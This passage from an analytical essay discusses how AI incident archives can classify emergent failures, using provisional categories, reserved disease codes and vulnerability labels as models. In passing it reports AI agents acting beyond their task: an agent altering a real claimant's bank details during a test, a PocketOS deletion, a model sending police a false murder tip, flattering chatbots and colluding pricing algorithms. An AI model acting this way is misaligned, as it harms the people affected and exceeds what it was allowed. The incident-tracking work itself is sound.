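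- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

These additions account for 9,629 of the study's 23,994 labels, or 40%. The paper calls this a 67% increase in coverage, which matches the ratio of new labels to old ones. The number of subcategories grew less, from 23 to 32.

The study is only indirect evidence about novel failures because its categories describe responses, and the same response can follow a new kind of failure or an old one. Switching off a system would be a corrective action if the firm did it to its agent after the stray form, or if the city did it to its website after finding the bug that shortened account numbers. Some of the gaps are also easy to explain, since a framework that recommends good practice would not be expected to list denial, however often companies resort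 to it. And because the researchers counted articles, a much-reported incident could contribute the same response many times.

The study does show the weakness of building categories from published frameworks alone. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that MIT's mitigation taxonomy drew on literature, not real incidents. The same is largely true of MIT's risk taxonomy. We could learn much more about emergent failures by checking its subdomains against real failures, as the study checked the mitigation categories against real responses.

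### Failures that never reach the record

No taxonomy can capture a failure that nobody reports. The AIID relies mainly on public sources, and few of those cover companies' private tests. Few AIID incidents have the MIT label "pre-deployment", although all three of the main 2026 cases began in tests.

Li and colleagues expect public databases to contain too many sensational and easily understood events, such as deepfake impersonations, and too few problems from design and development. Companies have little incentive, and usually no duty, to publish what goes wrong in their tests. Employees who use AI at work without permission may hide incidents. Both biases make the databases less likely to include emergent failures, which often need a technical explanation before anyone can see what was strange about them.

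Near misses are even less likely to appear. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They add that the signs of one incident may be spread across a developer, a cloud provider and the companies that build on the model, and that none of these can see all the signs. In the stray form case, the firm has a log of a successful test and the city has a complaint about a missing payment, and neither record looks like an AI incident until someone connects the two.

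Companies can miss failures in their own systems too, as Microsoft's monitors often did. Mandatory reporting would help with the failures companies know about, but Paeth and colleagues warn that some information would still be missing because logs can be inadequate, corrupted or destroyed.

The incident record can depend heavily on what developers disclose. A Claude model sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia, and if Anthropic had said nothing, the tip would probably have stayed unnoticed in a spam filter.

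Disclosure can also come late, as it reportedly did when OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach. Suppose the stray form incident happened in March but the company didn't disclose it until June, while another company's agent did the same thing in April and was reported that week. An archive sorted by report date would show the April case as the first of its kind, and anyone studying how quickly the failure spread would start from the wrong company and month. Editors can prevent this by recording the event and disclosure dates separately, and by searching for older cases whenever a new category appears.

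An editor could partly measure these gaps by searching the AIID for the roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that AI companies disclosed in 2026. For each one, the editor would note whether it had an entry, how long the entry took to appear and which labels it received. The share without an entry would be a minimum estimate of what the archive misses, since it leaves out incidents that the companies didn't notice or didn't disclose.

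### Why counts do not give a failure rate

Suppose an archive contains 10 stray forms from one year and 40 from the next. The number of records depends on how many tasks agents carry out, how often they fail and what share of the failures someone reports, so the increase alone doesn't show that agents became less reliable. The invented figures below show four ways the count could rise from 10 to 40.

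| | Agent tasks | Failures per million tasks | Share reported | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First year** | 10 million | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| **Next year, if people use agents more** | 40 million | 10 | 10% | 40 |
| **Next year, if agents get worse** | 10 million | 40 | 10% | 40 |
| **Next year, if reporting improves** | 10 million | 10 | 40% | 40 |
| **Next year, if agents get safer but use and reporting grow** | 40 million | 5 | 20% | 40 |

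In the last row, agents fail half as often per task, yet the archive contains four times as many failures. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs exposure data, meaning the number of tasks agents attempted. Outsiders rarely have this data, although agent companies could count at least some of the relevant tasks from their own logs. An analyst would also need some idea of what share of failures gets reported, which is harder to estimate because it depends on failures that nobody recorded.

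The same reasoning applies to failures with no records at all. If ten failures of a new kind happened and each had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the archive, there would be a 35% chance that none of them did. An empty category is therefore weak evidence that a failure doesn't happen, and weaker still if the people most likely to see it are the company's own testers.

Controlled tests avoid part of this problem because the tester knows how many times the agent ran, so UK AISI could give a rate for unsanctioned actions. This makes tests better than databases for measuring how often a failure happens under known conditions. But UK AISI's rate comes from one challenge, with a particular prompt and an open internet connection, and can't be applied directly to the millions of ordinary tasks that agents do for customers. Databases are better for showing that a kind of failure happens outside the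 laboratory.

### Testing a taxonomy on later incidents

The most direct test would be to freeze a taxonomy at one date and apply it to later incidents, but no published study seems to have done this for AI incidents. Existing studies mostly revise a taxonomy to fit a set of incidents or measure whether people agree when they apply it. Neither approach shows how well the categories would fit new kinds of failure.

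Such a test wouldn't be very difficult to run. Researchers could take the definitions and labelling rules as they stood at the end of 2024 and collect perhaps 200 incidents from before that date and 200 from after, without looking at their existing labels. Two people would then label all 400 in random order, using the same rules plus a "none of these fits" option. A separate group would read the fullest evidence available, such as the companies' technical reports, and decide which failures were alike and which were new.

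The older incidents are needed for comparison because some incidents of any age fit badly. If labellers chose "none of these fits" for 2% of the older incidents and 15% of the newer ones, that would count against the taxonomy, as would a clear drop in kappa. If that rate and kappa stayed about the same, and the incidents that the separate group considered alike mostly received the same specific labels, the taxonomy would have passed a fairly demanding test.

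The researchers would also have to check whether the broadest categories were absorbing the new cases, because a taxonomy with broad enough categories would produce few misfits even if it captured new failures poorly. At present, category 7.3 holds about 26% of the incidents with MIT labels on the AIID's website. If it held 26% of the older sample and 45% of the newer one, and the separate group found several quite different failures among the additional incidents, the taxonomy would have failed even though every incident had a label.

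Language models would reduce the labor involved. Mylius argues for automating classification partly because it would let researchers apply new taxonomies to old incidents, and the same tool could apply an old taxonomy to new incidents. But the training data of a model trained in 2026 may already include material about the later incidents, and perhaps about later versions of the taxonomy. The tracker's team told its human reviewers to ignore anything they knew from outside the reports. Researchers would find it harder to confirm that a model's labels don't rely on outside information, and they would need people to check at least a sample of them.

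Researchers could already run a smaller version of this test. The AI Incident Database's copy of the MIT taxonomy lacks the newer subdomain for multi-agent risks (7.6), so they could collect incidents that experts assign to 7.6 and see where the older list puts them. If nearly all of them went to one subdomain, someone using the older list could have found them together and noticed that they had something in common. If they were scattered among cyberattacks, fraud and lack of robustness, users could not have seen the pattern until someone added the category.

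## Should emergent failure be a category, a field or a provisional label?

Maintainers of an incident archive can handle emergent failures in at least four ways. They can leave these failures in a residual category such as "other", give them their own category, or add a field that annotators fill in for every incident. They can also put new kinds of failure in a provisional category, with rules for moving them out later.

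### One incident under four designs

Suppose the facts of the stray form come out slowly. In March a local newspaper reports that an unknown program changed a claimant's bank details and that she lost a month's payment. In June the firm publishes its logs, which show that the tester never told the agent to use the real website. By December the archive has eleven similar incidents from other firms.

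| Design | Label in March | Label in June | What an editor finds in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual category | "Unknown" | "Other" | Twelve similar incidents among many unrelated ones |
| Category of its own | "Unknown" | "Emergent failure" | The twelve, plus flattering chatbots and pricing algorithms |
| Field | "Cannot tell" | "Nobody directed this" | The same incidents, each with its other labels intact |
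| Provisional category | "Unknown" | "Other", with a note on what doesn't fit | The twelve in a class of their own, due for review |

Using "other" takes the least work and requires the fewest claims, but the editor has to notice the pattern herself. A separate category makes emergent failures easy to count, but the annotator has to choose it over "operational error", even though the firm did leave live links in its copy of the website.

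A field avoids that choice. Because the definition of emergent failure has two parts, it needs two questions, each with the answers "yes", "no" and "cannot tell":

- Did anyone direct the behaviour that led to the harm?
- Does a single defective part explain the failure?

A failure is classified as emergent if the answer to both questions is no. If annotators disagree about whether the PocketOS agent's blanket permission was a defect, they disagree only on the second question, so users can still find the incident by searching by answers to the first.

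A field is useful only if one of its values fits the incident. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes separate fields for severity, cause and eight kinds of harm. The four causes in its taxonomy are AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance errors, security vulnerabilities and human-related errors, so anyone classifying the stray form would have to choose AI misconfiguration or human-related errors.

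Under the provisional design, editors first file an emergent failure under "other" and must revisit it later. When a third similar incident arrives, they open a class for agents that act outside their test. They also set a date for reviewing the class, and the design works only if someone carries out that review.

### "Other" and "insufficient information"

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) shows what happens to residual labels over many years. It lists publicly known software flaws, and its analysts label each one with the type of weakness that caused it. They choose from a subset of the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains.

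The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has two labels for flaws that match nothing in its subset of weakness types. It uses "insufficient information" if the details are unknown or unspecified, and "other" if the subset doesn't include that type of weakness. An annotator using the same labels could mark the stray form "insufficient information" in March and "other" in June, once the details were known.

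The labels have been less effective at prompting revisions to the list. In *Fixing Invalid CVE-CWE Mappings in Threat Databases*, Şimşek, Xia and colleagues (2025) examined more than 280,000 vulnerabilities as of December 2024. Of these, 10.8% were labelled "other", 10% were labelled "insufficient information", and another 18.4% had no weakness label. The subset of weaknesses used for labelling contained 130 of more than 940 and had not been updated since 2019.

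Şimşek and colleagues say that a good match for the records with these two labels "certainly exists" in the full catalogue. That is plausible for "other", which is defined relative to the subset, but a longer list doesn't help when nobody knows what the flaw was.

The two labels are not always temporary. Both were among the ten that analysts removed most often between 2016 and 2024, but analysts also moved about 4,000 records into "insufficient information" in that period. Some of those moves may have corrected earlier guesses. An archive that copies these labels should also make someone responsible for reading the records under them.

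### Reserved codes for new diseases

In ICD-10, the tenth revision of its International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization (WHO) reserves codes U00 to U49 for provisionally classifying new diseases of uncertain cause. Some of these codes have no disease assigned yet and carry titles such as "Emergency use of U06.0". The NHS's *Chapter XXII Codes for special purposes* reproduces WHO's explanation that electronic systems can't always supply a new code in an emergency. If an unassigned code is already in the software, hospitals can use it as soon as WHO tells them to.

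WHO declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Its classification committee met the next day, and WHO assigned code U07.1, according to CDC's *New ICD-10-CM code for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19), October 1, 2020* (2020). The disease still had a temporary name, which WHO expected to replace and did on 11 February. The code stayed the same, so nobody had to renumber the earlier cases.

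WHO also separated confirmed cases from probable ones. U07.1 now covers cases in which a laboratory has identified the virus, and U07.2 covers those diagnosed from symptoms or exposure when a test is inconclusive or unavailable. Statisticians may count both as causes of death, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *WHO Classification*. An incident archive could similarly label emergent failures "confirmed from logs" or "suspected from news reports".

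In March 2020, WHO (2020) also added notes to the codes for SARS and for unspecified coronavirus infections so that coders would not use them for COVID-19. WHO later added five more codes to the same group, including one for the condition that can follow COVID-19 and one for adverse effects of the vaccines.

The system worked less well where the empty codes had not already been added. The US version of ICD-10 had no chapter for them, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first planned to introduce the COVID-19 code in October 2020. It then moved to an earlier date, and CDC's *ICD-10-CM Tabular List of Diseases and Injuries April 1, 2020 Addenda* (2020) adds the whole chapter.

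A disease can also stay in the provisional block for a long time. SARS, which spread in 2003, still has its code there. *ICD-10 Version:2019* notes that WHO moved Zika from the provisional code U06.9 to A92.5, among the infectious diseases, from 1 January 2019. The NHS list still has Zika under U06.9, though it must be more recent than that change because it includes codes for COVID-19 vaccines. Anyone who combined British and international records would have to search for both codes.

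WHO can tell health services around the world to start using a code, but no organisation has that authority over AI incident archives. COVID-19 also had a laboratory test almost from the start, while investigators have no comparable test for an emergent failure.

The ICD-10 codes are also for *new* diseases, so they are a better model for novel failures than for emergent ones. A behaviour stays emergent long after it has become familiar, so "Agent acts outside its test" would be a better title for a provisional category than "Emergent failure".

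### The case for a separate category

The argument for a separate category has three premises:

- Emergent failures need different evidence and different responders from attacks and ordinary malfunctions.
- If a taxonomy spreads these failures over several fields, nobody counts them.
- Failures that nobody counts give no early warning.

The premise about evidence is true of the stray form. To understand it, the firm needs the prompt, the pages the agent read and someone who can rerun the task many times. A programmer needs the website's code to investigate the bug that shortened account numbers, and the city's security team needs emails and network records to investigate a phishing attack. This difference in evidence also gives the US agencies' exclusion of prompt injection some appeal.

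Emergent failures do not all need the same evidence. If pricing algorithms settle on high prices, a competition authority needs price data from a whole market. The developer of a chatbot that flatters its users instead needs to examine how people rated its answers in training. These differences support having several specific categories better than having one for all emergent failures.

The premise about counting is mostly right for current archives, where search results depend heavily on the filters. However, the two-question field would also produce a count, and annotators could use it without dropping any other label.

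It is harder to judge how much warning a count would give. Twelve firms could each see one stray form and dismiss it as a fluke, and only an archive that grouped the twelve cases would show a pattern. But the alarm over agents in 2026 came mainly from a few detailed disclosures, and a rising count may only mean that people use agents more. Sidhu and colleagues' list of open problems includes how forecasters could identify early signs of novel failure modes. For now, a count is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a forecast.

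Together, the premises make a good case for a dedicated, searchable label, but not for an exclusive category that would replace an incident's other labels.

### The case against

A sceptic could say that "emergent" only means nobody has found the defect yet. Suppose the firm announces in June that its agent's behaviour was emergent. In July an engineer discovers that a browser extension had been redirecting the agent from the copy of the website to the real one. The failure had an ordinary cause, but the archive may never correct its record.

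Part of the answer is to use confidence labels, as GMF annotators do, and to report in stages. Sidhu and colleagues explain that reporters using the European Commission's draft form first give the likely cause of an incident and leave definitive root causes to the final report. An archive could likewise mark a failure as "suspected emergent" until someone has positive evidence, such as UK AISI's runs with sound prompts. Outsiders seldom have such evidence, so "suspected" would remain the accurate label for many records in a public archive.

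The label could also distract readers from a developer's mistakes. A firm would rather announce "emergent behaviour" than admit that it forgot to remove live links. The best response is to record both the emergent behaviour and any set-up error. Editors could refuse to accept "emergent" until the annotator has also answered whether a set-up error contributed. This would protect the record, but a journalist or press officer could still quote whichever label suits the story. A plain name such as "undirected action" would be harder to misuse in this way because it doesn't suggest that the behaviour was beyond anyone's control.

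Most incidents have several causes, which is a serious problem if emergent failure is an exclusive category. The visa forms incident probably involved both a practice page that failed to load and a model that looked for a substitute. One annotator could label it "operational error" and another "emergent failure", and both would be partly right. Allowing several labels solves this. The OECD's framework also distinguishes between incidents where the AI system was a direct cause and those where it was a contributing factor, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

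When incidents have multiple labels, category totals add up to more than the number of incidents, and annotators can avoid hard decisions by choosing every plausible label. Most coded records in the Agent Incident Registry have more than one OWASP code. Requiring separate evidence for each label, as GMF does, would limit how often annotators add labels just because they are plausible.

The remaining objection is that one broad class would hide important differences. A network barrier would have stopped the stray form but would do nothing about a flattering chatbot. The vulnerability database has had this problem with general labels such as "improper input validation". MITRE began marking such labels "discouraged" in 2019, but Şimşek and colleagues found them on 5% of vulnerabilities submitted afterwards.

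A hierarchy can reduce the problem. When analysts replaced one weakness label with another valid one, more than 90% of the changes stayed within the same branch of the catalogue, usually moving from a general type to a more specific one. A broad label can therefore be a reasonable first step if someone revisits it later.

These objections count strongly against an exclusive, permanent category called "emergent failure", but much less against combining a field that records whether a failure was emergent with provisional categories for new kinds of failure. Editors would use each provisional category to group early cases by what happened, and would close it once they knew where those cases belonged.

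### Exclusive, exhaustive and still informative

Sidhu and colleagues ask whether incident categories can be mutually exclusive (no incident fits more than one) and collectively exhaustive (every incident fits at least one) without becoming too coarse to be informative. For example, a taxonomy with only the categories "human error" and "everything else" would meet both conditions but give readers very little information.

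Robert Nickerson and colleagues, who study information systems, published a method for developing taxonomies in 2013. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions and require each object to have exactly one value in each dimension. A list of causes breaks this rule if an incident can have more than one of them. Maintainers can fix this by turning each cause into a question with the answers "yes", "no" and "cannot tell", so that every incident has exactly one answer to each question.

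Ten such questions, each with three possible answers, allow 59,049 combinations, so the taxonomy would no longer be too coarse. However, classifying 1,600 incidents would take a lot of work, because annotators would have to give 16,000 answers. Many of those answers might also be "cannot tell", in which case the taxonomy would cover every incident but provide little information about them. Maintainers should publish the share of "cannot tell" answers for each question and drop questions that annotators can rarely answer.

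### When a taxonomy is finished

Nickerson and colleagues' method runs in rounds until certain conditions hold. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026), which applies the method to programming mistakes, lists several. The researchers must have examined all the objects or a representative sample, and the last round must not have added, merged or split any category. The researchers must also judge the taxonomy concise, robust, comprehensive, extendable and explanatory. *A Live Extensible Ontology of Quality Factors for Textual Requirements* (2022) includes the further condition that every category contains at least one object.

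An incident taxonomy can meet these conditions only temporarily, because its maintainers can't examine future incidents. A list that needed no changes in December 2024 might need several by July 2026. Maintainers can also reserve codes, as ICD-10 does, despite the apparent conflict with the ban on empty categories, if they treat each reserved code as a number that becomes a category only when they define it.

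Meeting the conditions doesn't prove that a taxonomy is useful. The only sufficient test Nickerson and colleagues could offer was that other people use it. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 articles that build or evaluate taxonomies and found that only 56 evaluate one. Its extended version of the method adds an evaluation after the taxonomy is built. It also marks the steps designers can return to, so they can revise a taxonomy without starting again.

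### Getting into the AI Incident Database

Anyone who wants the AI Incident Database (AIID) to adopt a new taxonomy has to satisfy its editors. The *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) has seven principles, which cover relevance, scientific rigour, practical use, neutrality, maintenance, licensing and compatibility with other systems.

A taxonomy with the two questions about emergent failure would probably count as relevant, because it would not substantially duplicate existing taxonomies. It would also follow the rule that categories describe incidents without blaming anyone, as long as annotators recorded set-up errors as well. The requirement that definitions be clear enough to settle disputes would be harder to meet. The taxonomy's proposers would need to provide worked examples for cases such as the PocketOS deletion and measure how often annotators agree on them.

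The policy also prefers taxonomies that someone has already applied to all the relevant incidents, and organisations that will keep applying them. GMF annotators needed three to five minutes per incident, so one person would take about 80 to 133 hours to label 1,600 incidents, and a check by a second person would double that. A research group could manage this, but it is a lot to ask of a volunteer. The preference makes sense for permanent taxonomies but doesn't suit provisional classes, which are most useful when they have only a few records. The AIID could admit the taxonomy once and let its maintainers open provisional classes within it.

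### Revising categories without losing comparisons

Categories have to change with the technology, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that continually revising them makes it impossible to compare one year with another. If editors move some incidents out of an old category, its total falls even though the incidents themselves haven't changed.

Maintainers can measure this effect by labelling the same incidents under both versions. Suppose they move some incidents from subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", to a new class for undirected actions. If 7.3 contains 50 of one year's incidents under the old version and 40 under the new one, the ratio is 40 / 50 = 0.8.

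The next year, annotators use only the new version and put 44 incidents in 7.3. The old version would have put about 44 / 0.8 = 55 there, so such failures probably rose from 50. Without the ratio, a reader might think they had fallen to 44. The estimate assumes that the mix of incidents stayed roughly the same, so maintainers should repeat the comparison on a new sample every year or two.

Lawmakers need to be more cautious with provisional categories than archivists do because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, a legal definition fixes people's obligations. A company that must report "confirmed" incidents within 15 days needs to know that the category won't change in the meantime. Provisional categories are therefore better suited to analysis than to deciding who has a legal duty to report.

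### Rules for maintainers

The rules below follow from these precedents and arguments. The numbers in the rules are judgements that maintainers should adjust to the size of their archive.

Editors should open a provisional class when three incidents from at least two organisations fit the same description and two annotators have independently found no existing category for them. One incident is enough if it is severe. The title should describe the behaviour, not a suspected cause, and the class should have a permanent code in case the title changes. Editors should also state what evidence separates "suspected" from "confirmed", and add notes to neighbouring categories on what no longer belongs there.

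Every six months, the editors should review each provisional class and make it permanent, merge it into another, split it or renew its provisional status. After two renewals, they should have to choose one of the other options, so that no class stays provisional just because nobody made a decision.

Splitting the class makes sense if its incidents need different remedies and annotators can tell them apart from the evidence they usually have. Suppose that in seven of the twelve stray forms the agent followed a live link, and in five it went looking for the real website after the copy failed to load. Removing links would prevent only the first kind. Annotators could tell the two kinds apart from logs, but might not be able to from a newspaper report, so incidents without logs should stay in the parent class. The parent class's total should still include all twelve so that it stays comparable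 with earlier years.

Editors should retire a class if another covers the same incidents better, or if annotators can't apply it consistently even with clearer instructions. A lack of new records is a weak reason to retire a class, because the failures may be going unreported. When editors do retire one, they should never reuse its code, and should say which classes replace it. Şimşek and colleagues built a tool that suggests replacements for invalid weakness labels from the members of the old category. For about 7% of its test cases, the old category had no members on the database's list, so the tool had nothing to suggest.

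When a class is opened or split, a named person should be responsible for searching older records that may need the new label. Otherwise, most old labels may stay in place. Of 10,026 vulnerabilities that had prohibited labels in August 2021, only 502 had valid ones by December 2024 (about 5%, although the source paper gives 2%). New labels also need checking, because when analysts replaced 1,591 "discouraged" labels, more than half of the replacements were also invalid.

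Editors should keep the old label beside the new one, with the date of the change, and mark unsearched records "not checked". If they searched back only to January 2026 and marked everything earlier "no", a chart of the archive would show stray agents appearing suddenly that month, even if there were earlier cases.
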